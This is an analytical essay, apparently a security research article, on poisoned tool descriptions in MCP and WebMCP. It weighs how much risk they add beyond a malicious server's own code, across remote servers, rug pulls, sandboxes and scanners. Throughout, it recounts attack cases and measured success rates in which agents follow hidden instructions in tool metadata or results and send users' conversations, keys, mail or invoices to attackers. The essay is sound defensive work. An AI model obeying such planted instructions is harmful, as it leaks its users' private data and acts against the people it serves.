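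Poisoned metadata can expose the current conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a poisoned tool description makes the model forward every message so far to the attacker when the user types a trigger phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger can also be a pattern that suggests something valuable, such as an access key or the name of an internal project. Li and Gao tried to extract the system prompt, the tool list and the user's earlier messages through tool descriptions, and succeeded in all five runs for eight of their ten combinations. The two exceptions both used GPT-4o. However, Li and Gao also note that all four hosts store past conversations. If the files are on the user's disk in a readable form, the server's code can collect them directly.

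**Approvals for other servers' tools.** Poisoned metadata can get the agent to call another server's tool under an approval the user has already given. The server's own code can't use that approval unless it first takes control of the host, because approvals apply to the agent's calls, though the code needs no approval for what it does itself. Some approvals are very broad. Li and Gao describe an auto-run mode that covers every tool on every server. Embrace The Red found an "Always Allow" option in GitHub Copilot, and reported that Claude Desktop didn't ask before using Anthropic's built-in tools, such as search.

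Even a single-use approval can be too broad. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose user approves a reply to an email. The approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. A hidden instruction in an earlier email makes the agent use the approval to send private data to the attacker, and the system then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the agent can't send the private data unless it is identical to that reply. The paper's analysis excludes tool poisoning, but the broader approval would be just as easy to misuse if the instruction came from metadata.

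Poisoned metadata can cause actions under the user's name, but so can a thief with a stolen token. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers, notes that when a server puts a caller's token into its own requests, the receiving service's log names the token's original holder. Metadata may still leave a less suspicious trail, because the request comes from the user's usual host through their usual mail server, while a thief working from another machine might trigger an alert. This advantage shrinks where records are poor, and the NSA finds that many MCP implementations log nothing or only minimal details.

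### What a stolen token is worth

The critics have a good answer to most of these rows: code that steals a stored token gains most of what shadowing gains. In a setup like Invariant's mail experiment, if the trusted server's login is in a file on the user's disk, the attacker's code can copy it and read or send mail at any time, within the login's limits. Shadowing yields only the messages that the user sends while the poisoned server is connected, and only when the model complies. The NSA notes that MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and that the protocol doesn't specify how to refresh or revoke them. A stolen token may therefore remain useful for a long time.

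The same answer applies to the WhatsApp demonstration. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reported a serious weakness in a WhatsApp MCP server. The program that connected the server to WhatsApp accepted commands from the user's machine without authentication. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, any process running under the user's account could send WhatsApp messages and attach any file the user could read. The notice specifically mentions other MCP servers on the same machine. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.1.

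An open-source project called whatsapp-mcp keeps all of the user's messages in a database on the user's own computer. A malicious, unsandboxed server running on the same computer could copy that database without waiting for the agent to list any chats. Invariant may not have used whatsapp-mcp, but for such a server the WhatsApp history was quite possibly in *C* from the start. Invariant's demonstration proves that metadata can reach the messages, but not that the server's code can't.

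The critics can also point out that a process with the user's privileges can usually change the host's configuration as well as read it. It could replace the trusted mail server with an altered copy, or switch on automatic approval. *MalTool* also lists planting false records in an agent's memory among the things malicious code can do, which gets the attacker's text to the model without using metadata. If *C* includes everything the code could do after tampering with the host, very little of *A* lies outside *C*.

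### What remains

On an unprotected machine, poisoned metadata mostly adds access to authority that the server's code can't copy. For example, a cloud provider may hold the token, or the operating system may release it only to the program that stored it. The code would then have to find another login or tamper with the host, and either step could fail or attract attention. Poisoned metadata needs only a compliant model and whatever approval the host requires. In these cases *c* may be well below 1 even though the code can technically reach the asset, so the added risk can be substantial.

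The gap between *A* and *C* widens when the server runs on its operator's machine or inside a sandbox, because its code can reach less. The malicious process may then have no access to the configuration file, the WhatsApp database or the host's settings. If the agent can still use the user's mail and messages, the critics' answer about stolen tokens no longer holds.

Even where the agent is a confused deputy, an attack may not need poisoned metadata, because a malicious server can also send text to the model in its tools' results, which the server's code produces. Li and Gao tested fake error messages that asked for a missing parameter, and found that they succeeded more often than poisoned descriptions did. If returning such a message counts as an attack by the code, then malicious code can reach much of *A* with clean metadata, provided that the agent calls the tool. Poisoned metadata doesn't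 need the call, so it adds the most when the agent has no reason to use the malicious server, as with Invariant's fact of the day, which the agent never requested.

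## What changes when the server runs on someone else's machine?

The critics assume that the user runs the server as a local process, with the user's privileges. Code on a remote server doesn't have those privileges, so the later steps of the critics' argument, which all depend on them, fail.

The code's reach, *C*, shrinks to what the operator receives or already holds, while the agent's authority, *A*, stays the same. If Invariant's addition server ran remotely, for example, the agent could still read the SSH key and send it in the call, but the operator's code would normally have no other way to get it. For this harm, *c* is close to zero, so almost all the risk comes from the text.

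A remote server can still be dangerous with perfectly clean metadata, and for some harms poisoning it adds very little.

### What the operator can do with clean metadata

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, were an early set of remote tools. Each plugin ran on its developer's server, and ChatGPT read a description of it. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) read the descriptions and interface definitions of 268 plugins, then tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. They caution that a risky plugin isn't necessarily malicious, because bugs and careless design can produce the same behaviour.

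The operator of a remote tool receives the arguments of every call. A tool's definition can require more data than the tool needs, such as the user's whole question when a few keywords would do. PDF Exporter, a plugin that turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, received the text of the conversation, which in the researchers' test included login credentials. The plugin didn't need a hidden instruction, because the user had asked for the export.

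Some plugins openly asked users for secrets or access. ChatSSHPlug, which managed connections to remote machines, asked for users' passwords or private keys. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its own key to the list their machine accepted and then give it the machine's network address. Either method could let the operator log in. A remote operator can therefore sometimes get an SSH key, or equivalent access, by persuading the user instead of the model.

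The operator can also misuse any account access the user has granted, as Delimarsky pointed out about email. The operator can return false results too. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a travel plugin that shows only the flights that earn it the most money.

They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could take over a user's account on another service, and only 6 that could take control of the ChatGPT session through their text. These counts don't measure how much damage each plugin could do, but they support a weaker version of the critics' point, that an untrusted supplier can do a lot with the access users knowingly give it. For data that the agent would send to the server anyway, *c* can be close to 1 even though the server is remote.

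### What plugin descriptions could do

A ChatGPT plugin had two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model, and they didn't have to match. When the user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT put the model's description in its context. A user could therefore choose a plugin based on one description while the model followed the other.

AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT to reply only in English. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it and made a request in Urdu that didn't use the plugin, ChatGPT replied in English, although it normally answers in the user's language. Expedia's description included the line that the model "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" for travel questions. When the researchers enabled Expedia's plugin alongside two other travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

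Neither company seems to have been attacking its users, but the AMZPRO case is relevant because the plugin's code never ran. ChatGPT didn't call the developer's server, where the code was, so only the plugin's description could have changed the reply.

Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers maintained that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk.

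In May 2023, Johann Rehberger, who writes the Embrace The Red blog, showed how much authority an agent could have across remote services. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) summarises his demonstration. ChatGPT used the WebPilot plugin to open a web page that contained hidden instructions. It followed them, using the Zapier plugin to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail, and then used WebPilot to send the contents to the attacker by opening another web address.

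Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* calls this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery". Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* treats such attacks as a confused deputy problem and notes that OpenAI responded with guidance on user confirmation. Rehberger's attacker supplied a web page, not a plugin, so the demonstration isn't tool poisoning. But ChatGPT also read plugin descriptions in the same conversation, and a description that fooled the model could have directed it to the same Gmail mailbox, which WebPilot's own code had no access to.

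OpenAI later turned plugins into Actions, which, according to Iqbal and colleagues, have a similar structure and are part of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT. Remote MCP servers also work like plugins in that the operator keeps the code and the model receives the description.

### A login address that ran commands

A flaw in the user's software can let the operator of a remote server run code on the user's machine, which a malicious local server can do from the start. The security company JFrog disclosed one such flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025. It affected mcp-remote, a program that runs on the user's machine and relays messages between a remote server and a host that can only connect to local servers.

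JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how the attack works. The user adds the remote server's address to the host's configuration file, and the host starts mcp-remote. The malicious server replies that the user must log in. When mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page, the server returns a string that contains a command. On Windows, mcp-remote opens addresses through PowerShell, a program for running commands, so PowerShell runs the command. JFrog could run any command this way on Windows, but on macOS and Linux it could only start programs, with limited control over what they did.

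The model plays no part in this attack because the command runs during login, before the host has received a tool list. Until the flaw is fixed, the operator can do anything the user's account can do, and the critics' argument applies to the remote server as fully as to a local one.

The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation on the day of disclosure, but that listing does not cover later exploitation. By the day of disclosure, Cursor and Windsurf had begun to connect to remote servers directly, without mcp-remote. JFrog warned that similar flaws could exist elsewhere in MCP software.

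With a remote server, then, *c* for the SSH key is roughly the probability that the user's software has a flaw the operator can exploit, so it isn't exactly zero. An update can remove such a flaw, as it did here, but doesn't affect poisoned metadata.

JFrog also describes an attacker who doesn't operate the server. If the user connects without encryption, someone on the same local network can intercept the messages and send the malicious login address. That person could presumably rewrite the tool descriptions too. An encrypted connection to the server keeps outsiders from doing either, but it doesn't protect the user from the server's operator.

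### Rug pulls

A remote operator chooses which description to send each time the host asks for one. This makes a rug pull easy:

1. The operator offers a useful tool with a clean description.
2. The user, or a reviewer at the user's company, approves the server.
3. The operator changes the description on its own machine. Nothing changes on the user's machine.
4. The host requests the tool list again and puts the new description in the model's context.
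5. The user makes an ordinary request, and the model follows the new instructions.

The host may fetch the new text at its next connection or during a session, since a server can notify it that the tools have changed. A host that alerts users to changed descriptions, as Willison proposed, can stop the attack at this point.

In June 2026, Microsoft warned companies about hosts that don't do this. Its example is a finance team that builds an agent to help with suppliers' invoices. The agent can query the company's supplier database and use Outlook, and it connects to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves this server, but nobody does a separate security review.

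Later, a developer updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but among the formatting advice in the description there is now an instruction to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to the agent's next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. In some configurations a changed description doesn't trigger a new approval, so the instruction takes effect at once. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary along with the bank details. The server returns a normal answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

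Microsoft says it has observed these techniques in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents, but it gives no figures and withholds details of any affected organisation. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the discussion forum, describes the invoice case as an illustration rather than a report of a named victim. The warning is therefore good evidence of how such an attack could work but weak evidence of how often it happens.

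The example also shows that the operator could do some harm through code alone but needed text to do the rest. The server received bank details to check, so the operator could have changed its code to keep them, or to confirm a fraudster's account number as genuine, which might cost the company more than a leaked list of invoices. But the code had no access to the unpaid invoices until the agent sent them, so the operator had to influence the agent, and the description was a convenient way to do it. A poisoned result might also have worked, because the analyst's question caused the agent to call the server anyway, but the agent would then have had to make a second call to send the invoices.

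Microsoft advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions. This depends on reviewers reading the text. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, note that users sometimes let agents call several tools automatically without checking the definitions, inputs or outputs. A host that only asks such users to click "approve" again may not protect them much.

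Users of local servers can also pin the package, so that the host always runs the same version. Pinning keeps the code as it was when the user approved it, and usually the metadata too. However, a program can download its descriptions from the internet or switch them after a while, as Invariant's fact-of-the-day server did on its second launch. A reviewer who has the package can at least look for code that does this. With a remote server, the user has no package to pin, and an outside reviewer sees only the text that the operator chooses to send. The operator could send clean text to the reviewer and poisoned text to one customer.

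People often don't pin local packages either. JFrog's sample configuration for mcp-remote, for example, omits the version number, so the launcher, npx, can download whichever release is current. Pinning can delay fixes, and a user who had pinned version 0.1.15 would have kept the login flaw until they changed the configuration. But a user who accepts every update also accepts a malicious one. The attacker can then change both the code and the metadata on the user's machine, and the critics can again ask why anyone would bother with the metadata.

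### What outsiders can check

A registry or security company could watch for rug pulls by regularly reading remote servers' descriptions. But Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that most servers' descriptions in one sample couldn't be read without a login.

Sohail tried to connect to all 29 servers in the official MCP registry that offered a remote connection, and to 150 popular, moderately popular and little-used servers from Smithery, a commercial registry. Of these 179 servers, 76 accepted a connection. Of those 76, 63 required a login before listing their tools, 6 failed at a later stage, and 7 listed their tools without one. A scanner found no poisoned descriptions in those 7.

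Seven servers are far too few to show how common poisoning is, as Sohail acknowledges. The study also didn't count local servers, so it can't show what share of all tool servers are remote. The proportion that require a login depends heavily on Smithery, where 53 of the 56 reachable servers required one, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. The measurement date is also unclear, because the paper gives it as June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner.

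Whatever the exact figures, a login that keeps strangers away from a server's data can also hide its tool descriptions from scanners. A scanner with its own account could get past the login, but this would take time and require permissions. Sohail suggests that operators record each version of their tool definitions in a public, signed log. A host could compare the definitions it received with the log, which would make it harder for an operator to send special text to a single customer. Neither the log nor a login would show whether the text was harmless.

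### Websites that offer tools

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent. A shop's page might offer one tool for searching the catalogue and another for checking out, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to click. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, as in MCP. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, compares such a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's script instead of on the back end.

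WebMCP is still experimental. Websites can try it in a public trial that began with Chrome 149 (Google, 2026). In May 2026, the group behind it decided to seek an early review from security and privacy specialists, among others (W3C, 2026). W3C's slides from the same project, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, leave open which protections WebMCP should provide and which it should leave to the agents.

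A web page's script runs on the user's computer, but the browser mostly confines it to its own site. The script can't open the user's SSH key, and it normally can't read what the user sees on other websites. An agent in the browser, however, may be able to act on every site where the user is logged in. For example, a shop's tool description can enter the context of an agent that can read the user's webmail, which the shop's script can't do.

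This makes WebMCP the clearest current case where the agent has authority that the supplier's code lacks. Browsers already enforce the separation between websites, so by Chen's rule a description that gets the agent to carry data from one site to another exposes a vulnerability.

With WebMCP, an agent discovers a site's tools by visiting it. The user doesn't install anything, so a poisoned description could reach an agent that has merely followed a link. In guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) lists two ways to attack an agent through WebMCP. One is "malicious manifests", which are tool definitions with hidden instructions in their names, parameters or descriptions. The other is to put instructions in a tool's output, for instance in a stranger's comment on an honest site.

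Google points out that the danger exists without WebMCP. An agent that reads web pages can already encounter hidden instructions in their ordinary text, which a malicious site's owner also writes. A poisoned tool description may therefore add little to what the owner could do with a poisoned paragraph. This objection differs from the critics' because it compares the description with other text instead of with code.

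In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), Lee, Chang and colleagues tested attacks on agents that used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising script, but doesn't own the site. The agents had four tasks, including emailing a sales report and completing a purchase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent sent task data to the attacker by calling a malicious tool.

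In one attack, the script added a tool whose description included an instruction to always call it before some genuine step. This succeeded in 59% of runs on average, ranging from 38% for Claude to 78% for GPT-5.4. The agents still completed the user's task in 81% of runs, which means many users would have seen nothing wrong. In two other attacks, the script replaced a genuine tool with a malicious one of the same name. These succeeded in 94% and 100% of runs, but the agents completed the user's task in fewer than one run in five.

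The replacement attacks work through code. The script changes the list of tools, so the attack doesn't depend on the model following malicious text. In this experiment, code was more reliable than text but also more likely to break the task and alert the user. The tasks broke partly because the researchers built replacement tools that tended to stall the agent at its first step. A more careful attacker might have written a replacement that also did the genuine tool's job.

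The attack succeeded in 82% of runs when the script added the poisoned description before the agent had handled any sensitive data, but in only 28% when the script added it just before the final action. A mid-session rug pull can still work, but it seems to work less well once the agent has nearly finished.

These experiments don't refute the critics, because the attacker's script was already on the page. A script on a checkout page can often read the customer's address without an agent. Lee and colleagues excluded such attacks to study the tools. They showed that an agent will follow a poisoned WebMCP description, but they didn't test whether the description could make the agent fetch data from another site, which is where the description would add the most risk beyond that of the script.

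Google's guidance recommends that an agent interact only with sites relevant to the user's task, which would make that theft harder. A post on Google's blog describes a similar limit for Chrome's own agent, along with a second model that checks the agent's planned actions without reading untrusted content. If a shopping agent can't open the user's webmail, a poisoned description in the shop can't make it do so. The limit shrinks *A*, so it helps even when the model follows the poisoned description. It helps less when the task itself involves several sites, such as comparing an invoice in the user's email with an order on the shop's page.

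The guidance also recommends asking the user to confirm actions and assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly states otherwise. A malicious site writes both the description and the label. A separate Google (2026) page for website developers describes the read-only label as a way to help agents decide when to ask for confirmation, so a false label could remove a prompt that might have stopped an attack. When Lee and colleagues put a read-only label on a malicious tool and left its description neutral, the attack still succeeded in 87% of runs on average.

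## Does a sandbox around the server remove the danger?

A sandbox works well against theft by a local server's own code. It can keep that code from opening files on the user's disk, much as running the server on another machine would, and several critics of tool poisoning recommend one for that reason. But the server still sends its metadata to the host, and the agent that acts on the metadata usually works outside the sandbox.

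### What a sandbox restricts

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts don't sandbox local servers by default. It adds that users may think they are connecting an agent to Slack when they are running a stranger's code with their own credentials.

Developers often put servers in containers. A container gives a program its own files and network connection, but the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let the program escape. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends a sandbox for every server that touches the user's machine but advises against treating a container as a strong security boundary. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape, though it usually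 needs more memory and takes longer to start.

WebAssembly runtimes, by contrast, execute programs that are compiled to a portable format and start with no access to anything outside themselves. The standard interfaces between these programs and the system are called WASI. WASI's *Security* page explains that the runtime grants each ability separately, so a program without file access can't read files even if the runtime can.

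All three methods are popular for running untrusted code because they don't require anyone to decide whether the code is malicious. A reviewer may overlook a line that opens a private key, but the sandbox will still stop it when it runs. *MCPGuard* (2025) lists sandboxed execution, along with signatures and hash checks, among the established ways to validate code from outside suppliers. Web browsers and phones rely on the same idea when they run untrusted programs.

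### Default permissions in current products

The MCP Toolkit from Docker, a company that makes container software, runs each server in a container with one processor and 2 GB of memory. The server can't see the user's files until the user grants it a folder. The toolkit also blocks requests to and from tools if they contain secrets such as access keys, and Docker's list of settings for the toolkit's gateway has this filter on by default. The network is less restricted. The same list gives no default value for the option to block forbidden network addresses, so users apparently have to switch it on. In a sample log from Collabnix, a community site, a server starts with ordinary container networking, which normally allows access to the internet.

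The code editor VS Code has a sandbox for local servers, but only on macOS and Linux, and the user has to enable it for each server. Microsoft's descriptions of it are not fully consistent. According to one VS Code page, a sandboxed server can reach only the file paths and network domains that the user explicitly permits. But the *MCP configuration reference* has a setting for files the server may *not* read and none for files it may read, so a server can probably read any file the user hasn't excluded. The sample configuration excludes the folder that holds SSH keys, which would be unnecessary if the sandbox blocked reading by default.

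Windows has a preview feature that runs registered servers under a separate user account. According to Microsoft, these servers can use the internet but can't read the user's files without consent. The user gives consent per host application, not per server, so if they let a trusted server read their files, every other server connected to that host can read them too. Connecting a second server can then enlarge *C*, the reach of a malicious server's code, as well as the agent's authority.

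Some products restrict the network more tightly. ToolHive, a program that runs servers in containers, limits a server to the addresses in its permission profile. In the example in Stacklok's *Network isolation*, the GitHub server can contact only GitHub's domains. A server without a profile can contact any web address, although ToolHive still stops it from connecting to services on the user's own machine. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes a WebAssembly runtime for MCP tools that denies all access by default. But developers have to rewrite existing servers to run on it, as Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* acknowledges.

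### How the metadata gets through

A sandbox blocks operations such as opening a file or connecting to a network address. Sending a tool description requires neither. The server sends it in reply to a request from the host, over a connection that the sandbox has to leave open so the agent can use the server.

The host then puts the description in the model's context, where it can influence calls to the agent's other tools, as in Invariant's mail experiment. Those tools run with their own permissions, outside the malicious server's sandbox.

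Security guidance reflects this difference. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sandboxing against data theft and unwanted file access, but its main defences against tool poisoning are cleaning the input, adding guardrails to the model and isolating contexts. Docker, which sells sandboxes, points out in its guide *MCP Security* that a tool description can change an agent's behaviour without any new code.

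VS Code's sandbox may make a poisoned description more dangerous in one respect. When the user enables the sandbox, VS Code approves tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* presents this as a convenience, since an agent can operate a web browser without asking at every step. Automatic approval makes sense if the danger is what the server might do to the machine, but it also removes the approval dialog, which was the user's last chance to stop the theft in Invariant's first experiment.

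### One file in four configurations

Suppose a user has a confidential contract on a laptop and installs a malicious local server. The agent has a built-in tool that can read the contract, but it can send data over the network only through its connected servers. Assume that the model follows the poisoned description and that the user has approved all the necessary calls. These assumptions favour the attacker because the example is about what an attacker can reach by each route, not how often the attack works. "Code alone" means that the server sends the model no instructions, either in its metadata or in its results.

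Without a sandbox, the server's code opens the contract and sends it to the attacker. Poisoned metadata could get the agent to hand over the same file, but the attacker doesn't need the metadata.

If the sandbox blocks file access but leaves the network open, the server's code can't open the contract. But an agent following the poisoned description reads the contract outside the sandbox and puts the text in a spare parameter, as in Invariant's addition tool. The host passes the text to the server in an ordinary call, and the server's code can then send it to the attacker. The attacker needs both the description, to get the contract into the sandbox, and the code, to send it out.

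If the sandbox blocks file and network access, the agent can still pass the contract to the server, but the server's code can't send it anywhere. The code could return the text in the tool's result, but the agent has already read it. The theft therefore fails for now, though if the server can save the text and the user later allows network access, the code could send it then.

Now suppose the sandbox blocks the malicious server's file and network access, but the user also connects a trusted mail server, which has its own network access. The poisoned description contains an instruction to read the contract and email it to the attacker. The agent does this with its file tool and the trusted mail tool. The contract never enters the malicious server's sandbox, so blocking that server's network access doesn't prevent the theft. The server's code can't steal the contract alone, because it can't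 open the file or connect to the mail server.

| Configuration | Can code alone take the contract? | Can an attacker who adds poisoned metadata take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Yes, but the metadata is unnecessary |
| No file access | No | Yes. The agent passes the contract to the server, whose code sends it out |
| No file or network access | No | No. The agent can pass the contract to the server, but it stays there |
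| No file or network access, plus another server's email tool | No | Yes. The agent emails the contract |

The sandbox lowers the total risk, but it can raise the risk that poisoning adds. Suppose again that *c* is 0.95 without a sandbox and *m* is 0.6. Blocking file access lowers the attacker's chance of success from 98% to 60%, but the part due to poisoning rises from 3 percentage points to 60. With the email tool, *m* might be lower, because the model has to send a private document to a stranger and the user may notice the recipient.

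The second configuration is close to the default in Docker's toolkit and in the Windows preview, which both withhold the user's files but appear to leave the internet open. Docker's filter for secrets might detect an SSH key in a call, because keys have a standard format, but it is much less likely to stop a contract, which has no such format.

The third configuration is harder to achieve than it looks, because many coding agents can run shell commands or open web pages, and either ability could replace the email tool. Docker's toolkit also lets an agent find and add new servers during a conversation. A poisoned description might lead the agent to add a server that can send data, although the user may have to log in to that server first.

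A sandbox doesn't stop instructions in tool results either. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a demonstration server with one tool that returned software documentation and another that accepted feedback. When an agent submitted feedback, the reply included a claim that the company's IT department needed more information. It also included a request for the agent to collect the exact contents of its configuration files, which often contain passwords, and send them back through the feedback tool. The demonstration used a remote server, but a sandboxed one could return the same reply. In the second configuration, a server with clean metadata could therefore obtain the contract in two calls if the agent had a reason to make the first.

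### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of poisoned metadata with and without a sandbox around the server. Researchers do run servers in sandboxes, but mainly to protect their own machines. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), for example, puts ten real servers, including one for files and one for email, in containers so that a harmful action can't damage the host system or spoil other tests. A logger records the requests that servers send to outside services. This setup could probably test all four configurations, but the paper doesn't study the containers as a defence.

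There is better evidence that tool poisoning can succeed even if the malicious tool never runs. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark that puts malicious instructions in tool descriptions, as showing this. In that case, limits on the tool's code can't prevent the harm, though this is an inference from how the attack works rather than a test result. A direct test could also measure side effects of sandboxing, such as the approval prompts that VS Code no longer shows.

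### Confining the agent

Critics can reply that the agent should be sandboxed too. In the Hacker News discussion of CyberArk's article, one commenter argued that the attacks seemed to depend on a tool that reads the local disk, and that the best protection was not to install one. If the agent in the example can't read the contract, the contract is no longer within *A*, the agent's authority, and all the attacks through the agent fail at the first step, including the one by email.

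Products that confine agents often cover only some of the agents' tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses they can access. Anthropic says that Claude Code's file tools and MCP servers run outside this sandbox. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a similar arrangement, in which the sandbox covers shell commands and can cover tool servers, while built-in tools have separate permissions. A poisoned description that tells the agent to use its file tool could therefore avoid the shell's sandbox, and the file tool's own permissions would have to stop it.

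Anthropic advises limiting both file and network access, because an agent with an open network can send out an SSH key, and an agent that can change any file might plant a program that restores its network access. But users may not want both limits. One sample policy for Docker's sandbox for whole agents blocks the local network but leaves the internet open so that the agent can install packages. A malicious tool description could then get the agent to send out any file inside the sandbox.

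Even a strict sandbox around the agent may not prevent the attack in the email case. The user wants the agent to read certain documents and send mail, so the sandbox has to permit both. A network rule can allow connections to the mail server, but it doesn't normally distinguish a message to the user's accountant from one to the attacker. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* observes that network isolation gives limited protection when an agent can talk to several servers, because the agent can pass data between servers that the network keeps apart.

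Another Hacker News commenter proposed that a model may communicate with the outside world or have access to sensitive data, but not both. This rule would stop the theft in the second and fourth configurations. Someone replied that separating the two in time wouldn't be enough, because a model that can save data could wait until it was able to communicate. The first commenter clarified that the model should never have both abilities. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In the email case, the contract is the private data, the poisoned description is the untrusted content, and the mail tool sends the data out.

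The critics are right that confining the agent can make poisoned metadata harmless, but this doesn't support their original claim that poisoning gives the attacker nothing new. In the fourth configuration, the server's code is already fully confined, and the user has to restrict the agent because the poisoned metadata still works. Restricting the agent is also more disruptive than restricting the server, since an agent often needs the user's files and a weather server rarely does.

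### Separate sessions and limits on data flow

A less drastic option is to give each outside server its own session, with a separate conversation and set of tools. In the fourth configuration, the agent that reads the malicious server's poisoned description would then have no way to send mail. Separate sessions would also prevent the shadowing in Invariant's mail and WhatsApp experiments.

Separate sessions wouldn't help in the second configuration, which has only one outside server. If that server's session includes the file tool, the agent can read the contract and pass it to the server, whose code can send it out. The user would have to remove the file tool from the session or block the server's network access. The sessions must also share no memory or files, or the agent could save the malicious instruction in one session and follow it in another.

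Separate sessions prevent the agent from combining servers freely. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. With separate sessions, the agent couldn't look up a customer's complaint in one system, check the account in another and email a reply. The manager would have to copy the information between systems, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to do. Someone who wants only a weather report would lose almost nothing.

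Limits on data flow keep the servers together but restrict which other tools can receive each tool's data. *When MCP Servers Attack* proposes that the host block calls that don't fit the task, so that a request to inspect a file couldn't trigger a tool with web access. In the fourth configuration, a rule against emailing the contents of private files would stop the theft. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider the host a good place for such checks because it has access to the proposed call and can stop it before the tool runs.

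A rule this broad would also stop the user from emailing the contract to a lawyer. The host could ask for approval each time, but users who see too many requests may stop reading them. The host could instead allow the message only if the user, not a tool description, supplied the recipient. This would require tracking where each piece of text came from even after the model had processed it, which is the difficult part of the check Surapani and colleagues propose.

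The rule would also miss the attack in Invariant's mail experiment, which changed only the recipient of an ordinary message. A check on the recipient would catch this, but it would also have to allow messages to legitimate new correspondents.

Some products already let companies control individual calls. Docker's *MCP access policies* allow an administrator to choose which servers developers can register and which tool calls need approval. According to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, a rule that matches only a tool's name applies to every server that offers a tool with that name. A malicious server chooses its own tool names, so a rule that allows "send_email" without naming the trusted server could also allow a malicious tool called "send_email".

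## Do code review and scanning catch poisoned metadata?

A sandbox limits what a malicious server can do once it runs, while review and scanning are supposed to keep people from installing it. Defenders of the concept of tool poisoning think attackers could use it to get past these checks. A reviewer who would reject a program that opens private keys might accept one that only adds two numbers, even if its description contains malicious instructions.

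This opening depends on how often each kind of attack gets past the checks. If malicious code passes with probability *p* and a poisoned description passes with probability *q*, an attack that uses only code succeeds with probability *pc*, and one that pairs clean code with a poisoned description succeeds with probability *qm*. With the invented values from earlier, *c* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.6, poisoning the description is the better choice for the attacker only if it passes more than about 1.6 times as often as malicious code.

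Combining malicious code with a poisoned description can lower an attacker's chance of success, because the server then has to pass both checks. With these values and no checks, the combination would succeed 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the code alone. Once reviewers catch more than about 3% of poisoned descriptions, an attacker who already has working malicious code does better to leave the description clean.

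### What each check covers

| Check | What it examines | Malicious code | Poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | The source, if the supplier publishes it | Visible unless disguised | Visible, but easy to skip as documentation |
| Package malware scanner | The package's files and install scripts | Its main target | Usually just harmless text to the scanner |
| Metadata scanner | The tool list that the server sends | Not examined | Its main target |
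| Approving user | What the registry and the host display | Not visible | Visible only in some hosts |

Code reviewers can often check for poisoned text because it is in the source code they are reading. In many servers, the description is documentation written next to the function itself, and the MCP library sends it to the host. Li and Gao write that metadata "is not subject to static analysis" (examining a program without running it). That is true of ordinary code analysers, which look for dangerous operations, but Li and Gao also built MCPInspect, which extracts descriptions from source code and searches them for suspicious phrases.

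Invariant's mcp-scan, a metadata scanner, connects to a server, requests its tool list and examines the text. According to OffSecML, a collection of notes on AI security tools, mcp-scan also stores a fingerprint of each tool definition so it can report later changes. But the scanner has to start a local server to read its descriptions, so a malicious server's code can run before the scan produces a result. OffSecML strongly encourages running servers in WebAssembly virtual machines rather than relying on scanning alone.

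Reading descriptions from the source code avoids that danger, but it misses text the program assembles while running. MCPInspect, for example, can't extract tools that a server adds in a loop.

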